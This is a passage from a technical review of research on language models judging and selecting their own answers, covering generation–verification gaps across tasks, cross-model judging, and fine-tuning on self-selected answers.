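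Only Zhao and colleagues report results from a comparable range, with 200 solutions and 50 verdicts on each. Their judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, which carry less information than a score out of 10. An average of 50 such verdicts still has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, enough to reorder the top of a pool of 200. Averaging more verdicts might therefore have improved their selection further. That would be consistent with a later plateau, but nobody has run both procedures on the same model and questions to check.

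### Confidence scores in large pools

A score calculated from token probabilities is fixed for each finished answer, so repeating the calculation doesn't change it. A given pair of answers is therefore ranked correctly every time or incorrectly every time. All the ranking error is bias, and the only use for more computation is to draw more samples.

Kong and colleagues measured accuracy when selecting answers by the model's confidence from pools of up to 128 samples. On LiveCodeBench, picking GPT-OSS-20B's most confident program helped at first, but accuracy then fell steeply as the pool grew. With a Qwen3 model, accuracy didn't improve with more samples, whether the selector used average confidence or confidence over the last fifth of the response. On GPQA, however, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose with the number of samples when selecting by confidence over the last fifth.

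The decline fits their earlier finding that wrong programs tend to get higher confidence than correct ones on hard problems. The wrong programs' scores also spread further towards the top of the range. Under the theory of Yano and colleagues, this means selection on these problems gets worse from the second sample onwards. On easier problems, correct programs tend to get higher confidence, so extra samples can help. A benchmark contains both kinds of problem, so accuracy could rise at first and then fall.

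Their own score, which penalises early confidence, held up better. On LiveCodeBench with GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy kept rising up to 128 samples. On HMMT, its accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew but stayed above pass@1. They split the LiveCodeBench problems into three equal groups by difficulty. In the middle group, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 74.9% with average confidence and 88.6% with their score. In the hardest group, it was 13.4% with average confidence and 17.2% with their score.

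The difference is small in the hardest group, problems solved less than 20% of the time, because neither score separates correct from wrong answers well there. Average confidence did no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.50, and the new score reached only 0.61 to 0.62.

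## How the gain differs between kinds of task

The experiments with large pools of candidate answers mostly used mathematics, code and puzzles, where a judge can work through an answer step by step. The answer to a question such as who wrote a certain book has no steps to check. Even when checking is easier than solving, a model may not benefit, because it has to do the checking itself.

### Facts and sudoku under the same procedure

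Song and colleagues applied the same procedure to several tasks, using 21 models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They chose base models, which have had no post-training, because post-training may already include some self-improvement. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once. A filter kept the answers that passed a threshold, and the gap is how much more accurate these were than a random choice. On GSM8K, when the models reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting each answer, the gap ranged from zero to 4.1 points.

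As Song and colleagues had predicted, the models gained almost nothing from their own judgment on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. The gap stayed below one point at every model size and fell as low as −2.3 points, even though the models answered only 6% to 46% of the 3,610 test questions correctly and so had plenty of room to improve.

The score for each answer to these questions was only the probability of the word "Correct", which can hide a real gain. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same kind of score worked for most of these models on GSM8K, where Llama-3 8B gained 5.3 points, compared with 0.3 on Natural Questions. Too little variety among the 128 answers may also have contributed.

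Sudoku should suit self-selection much better, since solving a grid of arbitrary size is NP-hard and checking one is easy. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on 4×4 grids, each with a single solution, and let the models reason in writing both when solving and when judging. Most models still gained nothing, and the results for the largest ones varied widely:

| Model | All grids correct | Kept grids correct | Gap (points) |
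|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 25.8% | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | 7.2% | +5.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | 3.2% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | 0.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | 0.0% | −0.9 |

No model below 70 billion parameters gained as much as one point, but size alone wasn't enough, since Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B did worse after filtering. The gain in points also depends on how many of the grids were correct before filtering. If all puzzles were equally hard, filtering would have multiplied the odds of a correct grid by 3.6 for Qwen-2 72B and by 4.5 for Llama-3.1 70B. Llama-3.1 70B may therefore have been at least as good a judge as Qwen-2 72B, despite its much smaller gain.

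Complexity theory counts the steps of a machine that makes no mistakes, whereas a language model has to carry out each step in text. The models received each puzzle as a string of 16 digits. To check the first column, a judge has to pick out the digits in positions 1, 5, 9 and 13, and for the top-left quadrant, those in positions 1, 2, 5 and 6. It must check twelve such groups and compare the grid with the original clues.

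Occasional errors don't explain a gap of zero, though. Changing one digit in a correct grid breaks a row, a column and a quadrant. A judge that detected each broken group only half the time would miss all three in just one such grid out of eight. The models that gained nothing must have missed nearly all the broken groups, or rejected correct grids about as often as wrong ones. Song and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on plenty of checked mathematics but little checked sudoku, though they proposed this after seeing the results and didn't test it. It would explain why many smaller models can judge school mathematics but not a 4×4 grid.

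### Choosing one of four answers

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found almost no gain from self-selection on any kind of task. To compare generating with judging, they had a model write four answers to each question, then pick one after seeing all four. The generation score is the score of an answer picked at random, and the discrimination score is the score of the model's pick. Both use the same pool of answers and the same marking, so the discrimination score minus the generation score is the gain from self-selection.

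The experiments covered 14 models, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4-turbo. The tasks were GSM8K, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The models also answered the open-ended instructions of MT-Bench, and GPT-4 scored their replies out of ten. The average change was −0.8 points on GSM8K, −1.0 on TriviaQA and +0.1 on TruthfulQA, and −0.06 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

The only two statistically significant gains were on TriviaQA, 3.2 points for Llama-2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo. TriviaQA had almost 18,000 questions, enough to detect small differences. Llama-2 70B also gained 2.2 points on GSM8K, but with 1,319 questions that gain wasn't significant. The experiment could therefore have missed gains of the size Song and colleagues measured.

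The multiple-choice format explains some of the losses. If a model didn't reply with a valid option number, Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of the worst answer in the group. A judge that chose at random but sometimes gave an invalid reply would therefore score below pass@1. Invalid replies were usually rare, but Llama-2 7B gave them on 25.8% of TriviaQA questions, and its accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. Without that model, the average change on TriviaQA would be +0.2 instead of −1.0.

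If invalid replies were equally common on easy and hard questions, counting them as random picks would restore at most 9.6 of the 16.9 points that Llama-2 7B lost. When the researchers asked the model to write out its chosen answer instead of giving a number, its accuracy rose to 29.3%. Invalid replies were about as common as before, so the numbered options must also have caused some bad choices.

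Other losses persisted when the format changed. Llama-2 70B Chat solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems with a random sample and 36.6% when it chose among four samples. Scoring each answer separately raised the latter figure only to 37.9%. Extra worked examples and reworded instructions didn't produce consistent gains for the Llama-2 Chat models either.

Five base models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison on GSM8K:

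| Model | Gain when choosing one of four | Gain when accepting or rejecting 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | +1.1 | +3.9 |

The first column of gains comes from Jiang and colleagues and the second from Song and colleagues. Choosing among four answers gave the smaller gain every time, by 2.6 points on average. The two groups also used different prompts. A small pool reduces the gain because it may contain no answer the judge would accept, but it shouldn't turn a gain into a loss, as happened with Llama-3 8B. The format probably hid gains of a few points on mathematics but is unlikely to have hidden large ones.

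Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 did gain in this format, by between 4.2 and 6.0 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. These models learned mainly by restoring missing or corrupted text instead of always predicting the next word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training may partly explain the other models' poor judgment. However, the Flan models also learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

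### Facts that a model can recognise but not state

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about facts. They distinguish three reasons why judging might be easier than generating. A factual gap is like the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. A computational gap exists where checking takes less work than solving, as in sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists where a model can tell good writing from bad but cannot write well. They study facts because these have definite answers and come from identifiable training sentences.

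Nobody outside a model's developer knows how often the model has seen a real fact, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts and wrote ten training sentences for each. One fact was that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. During training, they asked each model to state the facts and to judge both correct pairings and incorrect ones, such as Hoibalbali with malaria.

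Every model learned to verify the facts before it could state them. For a time, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. Generation caught up with verification in most models after more training, but it never did in Phi-4 Mini. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it did not show when the gap opened or closed.

When the researchers trained the models further on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in larger models. Self-selection might help with these facts if an occasional sample still contains the right answer, but Davidson and colleagues didn't test best-of-n.

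Updating a fact caused a different problem. The researchers rewrote the training sentences with a new answer and continued training. The models began to state the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted the old one too. No training sentence had said that the old answer was now wrong. If a pool of samples contained both answers, a model like this could not reliably choose between them.

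### Checks on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on records from 2002 to 2024. The records were S&P 500 closing prices, NBA scores and winning lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. For each record, a model had to state the value, accept the true value and reject an altered one. Altered prices were off by up to 2%, and altered NBA scores by one to ten points.

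With little reasoning, GPT 5.4 stated 45% of the values correctly. It accepted 82% of true values and rejected 64% of altered ones, for an average verification accuracy of 73%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 65% correctly and had a verification accuracy of 83%. Recent, widely reported values were easy to state and to verify, while old lottery numbers were hard to state and to verify. The gap between stating and verifying was widest for values between these extremes.

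More reasoning hardly changed how many values the models could state. With it, GPT 5.4 accepted more of the true values (90%) but rejected fewer of the altered ones (61%). At both reasoning settings, it was about 2.3 times as likely to accept a true value as an altered one, so more reasoning hardly improved it as a filter.

Davidson and colleagues calculate these gaps by subtracting generation accuracy from verification accuracy. The gaps do not measure gains from selection, because guessing scores 50% on verification and close to zero on generation. GPT 5.4 Nano had the largest gap in its family, 39 points, because it stated no values correctly and its verification accuracy was 39%. That is worse than guessing, and the model accepted altered values more often than true ones.

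The same problem affects the version of the gap defined for a model's own samples. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly and rejects every answer it sees. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time, so the gap between its accuracy at judging and at answering is 80 points, but its selections are no better than random.

### Supplied errors and a model's own errors

The results on facts seem to conflict. Models can verify facts they can't state, but they gain almost nothing from judging their own answers to Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models Song and colleagues tested had seen the facts often enough to close the gap between verifying and stating them. This could be true of the questions those models answered reliably, but it is less convincing for the rest, since even the best model got more than half the questions wrong. For Davidson's explanation to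 hold, the models must have learned most facts either well enough to state or too poorly to recognise.

A better explanation is that the wrong answers come from different sources. In the tests by Davidson and colleagues, the researchers supplied them, but in self-selection the model generates them itself, so they were already probable enough for it to produce.

The gain from filtering could depend heavily on how often a model accepts its own wrong answers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated 50% of the scores correctly. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the true ones and 12% of the altered ones. If it judged its own samples equally well, keeping only the scores it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. If it instead accepted 70% of its own wrong scores, accuracy would rise only to 53%. The 70% is hypothetical, but a test on altered scores can't rule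 it out.

Two experiments support this explanation indirectly. Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers in TriviaQA pools with correct answers to other questions, so a question about a person might have a city among its options. Selection then beat random choice by a large margin. On GSM8K, multiplying or dividing the wrong answers by 100 also improved selection. The judges could evidently use the multiple-choice format when the errors were easy to spot.

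Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in current models with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that rank a week earlier or later. The difference faded as the weeks grew further apart.

Neither experiment compares a model's own errors with supplied errors of equal quality. A direct test would give the same judge both kinds of wrong answer to the same questions. Without that test, plausibility is the most likely explanation, but it hasn't been established. It fits the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, since a model may recognise a correct answer it rarely writes and still accept the wrong answer it writes most often.

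### Gains by kind of task

The measured gains are largest on some programming and reasoning problems and smallest on facts. Task type is only one possible cause, because the results for facts come from older models and mostly smaller pools of candidate answers than the best results for reasoning. Open-ended instructions and judgments of harm both lack an answer key, so the gain on open-ended instructions was measured with GPT-4's scores. For vision-language models, Wu and colleagues compared self-verification with voting, so its gain over random choice is unclear.

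| Task | Gain over random choice (points) | Models | Study and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: Natural Questions | −2.3 to +0.8 | 21 base models, 0.5B–72B | Song and colleagues, 2024 |
| Facts: TriviaQA | −16.9 to +3.2 | 14 models, Llama-2 7B to GPT-4-turbo | Jiang and colleagues, 2024 |
| Common misconceptions: TruthfulQA | −4.7 to +2.1 | The same 14 models | Jiang and colleagues, 2024 |
| School mathematics: GSM8K, accept or reject | 0.0 to +4.1 | 21 base models, 0.5B–72B | Song and colleagues, 2024 |
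| School mathematics: GSM8K, one of four | −5.9 to +2.2 | 14 models, Llama-2 7B to GPT-4-turbo | Jiang and colleagues, 2024 |
| Competition mathematics: AIME | About +7 | GPT-5.4-mini | Jain, 2026 |
| Puzzles: 4×4 sudoku | −1.8 to +17.0 | 21 base models, 0.5B–72B | Song and colleagues, 2024 |
| Reasoning: LiveBench Reasoning | +24 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 |
| Programming: hardest LiveCodeBench problems | +23.7 | GPT-OSS-20B | Singh and colleagues, 2026 |
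| Software repair: SWE-bench Lite | +7.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Singh and colleagues, 2026 |
| Open-ended instructions: MT-Bench | −0.5 to +0.2 on a ten-point scale | 13 models, Llama-2 7B to GPT-3.5-turbo | Jiang and colleagues, 2024 |

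## Exchanging the judge and the generator between models

Self-selection can fail either because the model is a poor judge or because its wrong answers would fool most judges. When one model plays both roles, a small gain doesn't show which cause is responsible. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the generator's answers fixed while changing the judge, then keeping the judge fixed while changing the generator. Testing every pair produces a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each generator, where the diagonal holds the cases in which a model judges its own answers.

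### Reading the grid

Suppose a weak model A and a strong model B check each other's wrong answers as well as their own:

| Judge | A's wrong answers rejected | B's wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 40% |

Model B catches 80% of model A's mistakes but only 40% of its own. Most of this 40-point gap arises because B's mistakes are harder to catch, as A's catch rate is also 30 points lower on B's mistakes than on its own. Only the remaining 10 points are specific to self-judgment.

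With more models, researchers can instead subtract each generator's average and each judge's average from the scores, then add back the overall average. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) does this for 11 vision-language models that graded one another's conversations. The largest remainder was 12.9 points, for the weakest model grading itself. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific requests, makes a similar adjustment but warns that the remainder may reflect a real disagreement about quality. Checking the scores against an answer key shows whether it does.

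### Scaling in base models

Song and colleagues exchanged judges and generators within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families of base models. When they varied one model and kept the other fixed, the generation–verification gap grew with the judge's pretraining computation and shrank with the generator's. The gap wasn't always positive when a smaller model judged a larger one's outputs.

The first result is clear evidence of better judging, because every judge saw answers from the same generator. The second is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues attribute it to stronger models making mistakes that are harder to detect, but stronger models also leave less room for improvement. The table shows what happens to a single question if a judge always accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones:

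| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.9% | 12.9 | 14% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 22.7 | 45% |
| 80% | 91.4% | 11.4 | 57% |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 61% |

Neither the gap in points nor the relative gap measures judging skill alone, because both change from row to row even though the judge is equally good in every row. The gap in points rises and then falls, while the relative gap keeps rising.

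The same problem affects Song and colleagues' best-known scaling result, in which each model judged its own answers. On GSM8K, when the judge reasoned in writing and gave a score out of ten, the relative gap grew with pretraining computation, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The Qwen-2 models illustrate the difference:

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
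|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

If all the questions were equally hard, filtering would have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.03 for the smallest model, 1.12 for the two middle ones and 1.16 for the largest. Filtering improved with size, but between 1.5B and 7B the relative gap grew by more than a third while the odds multiplier barely changed. Higher accuracy probably accounts for much of that growth.

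The trend also depends on the judging prompt. When each answer's score was the probability of the word "Correct" and the filter kept the highest-scoring answers, the relative gap for Qwen-1.5 was 15.8% at 7B, −15.5% at 14B and 18.7% at 72B. Even with written scores, the relative gap didn't always grow with model size, falling from 6.9% at 4B to 5.5% at 7B.

### Which errors judges miss

A more direct way to compare generators' errors is to count how many a judge rejects. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o, using each as both generator and judge. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, knowledge and reasoning about short texts. The judge reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting each answer. When comparing generators' errors, the researchers kept only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least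 once, so that the comparison didn't use harder problems for stronger generators.

Judges caught far fewer errors from strong generators than from weak ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B as the judge rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer, keeping only the answers it accepted would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 3.1 for Llama (1/0.32) and by 1.2 for Qwen3 (1/0.83). On a question that each generator gets right half the time, this would raise accuracy to 76% for Llama and 55% for Qwen3.

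Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, which could have made the second figure worse, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, as did two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each verdict. In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, strong generators carried an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution, while weak ones contradicted themselves.

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the generators, and found that it mostly affected how judges treated correct answers. Judges were more likely to accept correct answers on easier problems. Their rate of rejecting wrong answers showed no consistent trend, although the two long-reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems. This is probably because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems their own answer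 is usually wrong, so they reject correct ones.

This can make a judge less accurate than a coin flip. If a question has three options and the judge always settles on a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and wrong answers, is 25%. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracies below 50% on hard reasoning questions.

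A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own success at solving problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a judge was largest for weak and medium generators. When Qwen2.5-72B was the generator, neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty.

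Filtering answers with a judge can bring a weak generator's accuracy close to that of a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

### Judging oneself and judging others

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models judge their own answers less well than those of other models. They used 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, including sudoku, competition mathematics and factual knowledge. They sorted the models into seven families, counting base and post-trained versions separately. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy.

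Among post-trained models, gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models gained a little. Gains were larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on factual ones.

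These averages from Lu and colleagues don't establish a blind spot, because they don't correct for differences between the generators. When a strong model judges itself, the generator is also strong, but many of the generators from other families are weaker and make mistakes that are easier to catch. In the invented grid, this difference alone accounts for 30 of the 40 points by which B does worse on its own answers.

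In their comparison of 108 pairings of smaller models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when the judge and generator wrote similar solutions. This could be because similar models share misconceptions. But accurate models may also write similar solutions because both are often right, so similarity may partly reflect the generator's strength. In 24 pairings within families, the gains were too small to show a clear relationship.

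Like pooled AUROC, verifier gain is higher when a judge recognises easy questions. If a model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a judge that accepts only the answers to the first has a verifier gain of 40 points (90% minus the average of 50%), even if it cannot choose between answers to the same question. Lu and colleagues checked the measure by pairing each of 12 generators with each of 12 judges and letting the generator resample up to ten times until the judge accepted an answer. Verifier gain correlated well with the actual improvements, which supports using it to rank pairs but not to estimate the size of the improvement.

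### Whether the gap grows with capability

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions. Post-training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, but it also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from judging themselves. Their gains from judging other model families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

This seems to contradict the growth that Song and colleagues found, but they measured relative gaps in base models, whereas Lu and colleagues measured absolute gains before and after post-training. A large rise in accuracy can shrink the absolute gain even if the judge stays the same, but it can't by itself explain why the models accepted more wrong answers. Post-training changes the generator as well as the judge, so harder errors could explain it. The better results on other families' answers suggest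 that the judges improved but the models' own mistakes became harder to catch.

Lu and colleagues propose that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check finds little. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but a keyword count across four model families can't separate the effect of self-checking from other differences in training.

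Post-training doesn't always reduce the gain. On 4×4 sudoku, filtering raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen-2 72B from 8.2% to 31.1%, a gain of 23 points, compared with 17 for the base version. The two versions started from almost the same accuracy, so the instruction-tuned one was better at filtering its own answers. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap didn't grow steadily with size in the post-trained Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 models. It did grow in Llama-2-Chat, but that family has only three models.

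Newer reasoning models also gain from their own verdicts on tasks that remain hard for them. Singh and colleagues found this with GPT-OSS-20B on hard programming problems, and Buvanesh and colleagues found it with Gemini-3.1-Pro on Terminal-Bench. In both studies the judge compared answers repeatedly, while Lu and colleagues used a single yes-or-no verdict on each answer.

On any fixed benchmark, the absolute gap must close as accuracy approaches 100%. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall for facts, as models learned first to verify them and then to state them. We don't yet know whether the relative gap keeps growing in current post-trained models, because Song and colleagues saw this growth mainly in base models released by 2024.

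### What a different judge adds

A different judge may improve accuracy because it knows the answers, so the gain doesn't show that the generator had judgment it wasn't using. If a generator is right 40% of the time and the judge can solve 80% of the questions, the judge can raise accuracy by solving each question and accepting only matching answers. This requires no skill at assessing the generator's reasoning and doesn't use the generator's own judgment. The rise in cross-family gains after post-training may have the same cause, since post-trained judges solve more problems.

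*Selecting or Solving?* separates what a judge achieves by solving the question on its own from what the candidate answers add. On TempCompass, a set of 1,574 questions about videos, selection by a different model reached 87.2%, compared with 79.2% for majority voting. The paper cautions that a large contribution from the candidates indicates a judge that can select among answers but is weak at solving the questions, rather than a strong judge.

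A judge from another developer also doesn't guarantee different errors. *RubricRefine* (2026) had GPT-4.1 write programs that use software tools, then revise them after feedback from a judge. The success rate was 85.2% with GPT-4.1 as its own judge (ten trials) and 86.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (three trials), a difference well within the noise. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), different judges tended to disagree with human votes on the same comparisons, and the majority verdict of five judges was no better than the best single judge. Other pairings look more promising. In a preliminary experiment by Buvanesh and colleagues, replacing Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts with those of other models could reduce the systematic errors that remain when a model judges itself repeatedly.

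## Fine-tuning a model on the answers it selected

Selection improves only the answer to the current question, so the model has to write and judge new samples for every question. To make the improvement last, developers fine-tune the model on its selected answers, aiming to make a single sample as good as a selected one. If this works, the model has used its advantage in judging answers to get better at writing them.

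### A test for absorption

Take the two-verdict judge from the earlier example, whose filter raised accuracy from 30% to 53%. If the model absorbs that advantage, pass@1 rises to about 53% after training, and the generation–verification gap shrinks when the trained model judges its own new answers. Song and colleagues express the expected rise as an inequality:

accuracy after training − accuracy before ≥ gap − update error

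The update error is the difference in accuracy between the trained model and the filtered answers it learned from. If the gap is 4 points and the update error is 1 point, training raises accuracy by at least 3 points.

How quickly the gap shrinks depends on whether the judge repeats its errors. If it always gives the same verdict on a given answer, only the first round of training helps. After that round, the model writes only answers that the judge accepts, so the filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 53%. If each verdict is instead an independent draw, every round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 80/30, the ratio of the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. Accuracy then rises from 30% to 53%, 75% and 89% over three rounds.

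If the gap vanishes while many answers are still wrong, this therefore suggests that the judge keeps making the same mistakes. Training may also have damaged the judge, because the generator and judge share weights. Asking the original model to judge the trained model's answers would distinguish between these explanations.

### Other causes of a higher score

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without teaching it the judgment used to select the answers. The model may learn the required answer format, and it may also change the length of its answers, which affects the score if unfinished answers count as wrong or if the evaluator prefers long ones.

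A third cause is a narrower output distribution. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Jiaxin Huang and colleagues sampled a model's reasoned solutions to unlabelled questions and trained it on those that agreed with the majority vote. In the earlier example with scattered errors, a model that learned to give the majority answer of 32 samples would raise its pass@1 from 40% to 97% without judging anything.

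Even training on unfiltered samples can narrow a model's distribution, depending on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A 60–40 split between two tokens becomes 64–36 at a temperature of 0.7, and a model trained on such samples learns the sharper split. The best control is therefore a second copy of the model trained on unfiltered samples drawn with the same settings, because only the difference between the two copies can come from the verdicts.

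### Repeated rounds of filtering and training

Song and colleagues repeated the cycle with four Qwen-1.5 base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote answers, reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting each one, and trained on those it accepted. The models had little to gain on GSM8K, since the initial gaps were between 1.8 and 4.1 points. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every model size. On the harder MATH problems, this took about four rounds.

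When the 7B model instead used the probability of the word "Correct" as its verdict, the gap dropped to nearly zero after one round. This fits the calculation above, because that probability is fixed for a given answer. Written verdicts can vary, but when Song and colleagues collected 64 of them on each of a set of answers, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time for most answers.

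Part of the first-round improvement came from formatting. Before training, the 7B and 14B models both scored higher when the marking program accepted a correct answer in any format than when it accepted only the required one. This gap disappeared after one round. Both models' accuracy rose by more than the gap, so formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. Someone comparing benchmark scores before and after training would have mistaken the formatting gain for better mathematics.

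Training also reduced the variety of answers. Pass@N rose over the rounds when N was small but fell when N was large. A hypothetical example with two questions shows how both can happen. Before training, the model answers the first question correctly 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time. After training, it answers the first correctly 95% of the time and the second never, because the judge accepts a popular wrong answer to the second question. Average pass@1 rises from 35% to 47.5%, while average pass@32 falls from 98% to 50%.

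To find the cause, Song and colleagues replaced the 7B model's judgments with the answer key, and pass@N no longer fell. It still fell when the much larger 72B model judged the 7B model's answers. They conclude that the generator converges on wrong answers that an imperfect judge accepts. Their sampling temperature of 0.7 may have contributed by making popular wrong answers more common. Using the answer key would have hidden that effect, since it removes wrong answers regardless of why they are common.

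### Training on unanimously accepted answers

A stricter filter should let fewer wrong answers into the training data. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, built one for three Qwen3 models that had already gone through post-training. They took about 53,000 mathematics, 26,000 science and 9,000 programming questions from a public collection and discarded the answers. Each model wrote eight solutions per question and checked them in three stages:

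1. The model guesses the question from the solution alone, then judges whether its guess matches the original question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model runs each stage five times, and a solution has to pass all 15 checks. If a wrong solution had an independent 70% chance of passing each check, it would pass them all 0.5% of the time. A correct solution with a 98% chance per check would pass them all 74% of the time. But repeating the checks doesn't filter out a wrong solution that the model misjudges every time.

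Lee and Liang trained each model on the first accepted solution to each question. They also applied the same filter to the original models at test time, which takes up to 168 calls per question: 8 to write the solutions and 160 to check them. The trained models answer with one call. This comparison on two mathematics competitions comes close to the first half of the absorption test:

| Model | Benchmark | Original, one sample | Original, filtered at test time | Trained, one sample |
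|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME 2026 | 9.7% | 10.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HMMT | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | 59.3% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT | 39.3% | 45.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2026 | 62.0% | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT | 42.3% | 47.0% | 48.7% |

The trained model did better than the filtered original in five of the six comparisons. Before training, the model has to write and check solutions to all the training questions. Leaving out the fine-tuning itself, the mathematics model uses less total compute than the filtered original after roughly 53,000 test questions.

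The paper's abstract reports a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics for the 4B model, but that is the sum of the gains on the two benchmarks, and the average is 8.4. The gains it reports in science (11.1 points) and coding (8.3) are also sums, with averages of 5.6 and 4.2.

Some of the models' scores before training are odd. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions, the 0.6B model scored 12.3%, ahead of the 4B model at 8.5% and the 8B model at 8.7%. The 4B model also beat the 8B model on both programming benchmarks, by 6.5 and 5.1 points. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would score 25%, the 0.6B model scored 16.7%. Training raised its score to 26.4%, one of the largest gains in the study but still close to chance. Unfinished or unreadable answers could explain a score below chance. Lee and Liang removed such answers from the training data before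 any judging, so the models may have gained partly by learning to finish their answers.

They ran the unfiltered control on the 4B model, along with nine versions of the filter that varied the number of solutions and the number of repeated checks. The table gives gains in points, averaged over each subject's two test benchmarks:

| Subject | Unfiltered | Average of nine filters | Eight solutions, five repeats |
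|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 | +3.9 | +8.4 |
| Science | +3.3 | +3.6 | +5.6 |
| Programming | −1.6 | +2.3 | +4.2 |

The verdicts clearly helped in programming, where training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. In mathematics and science, unfiltered solutions already produced part of the gain, and the average filter added little. The headline mathematics result depends heavily on a 10-point rise on AIME 2026 with one filter, or three of the test's 30 problems. The other eight filters raised that score by only 1.0 to 4.7 points.

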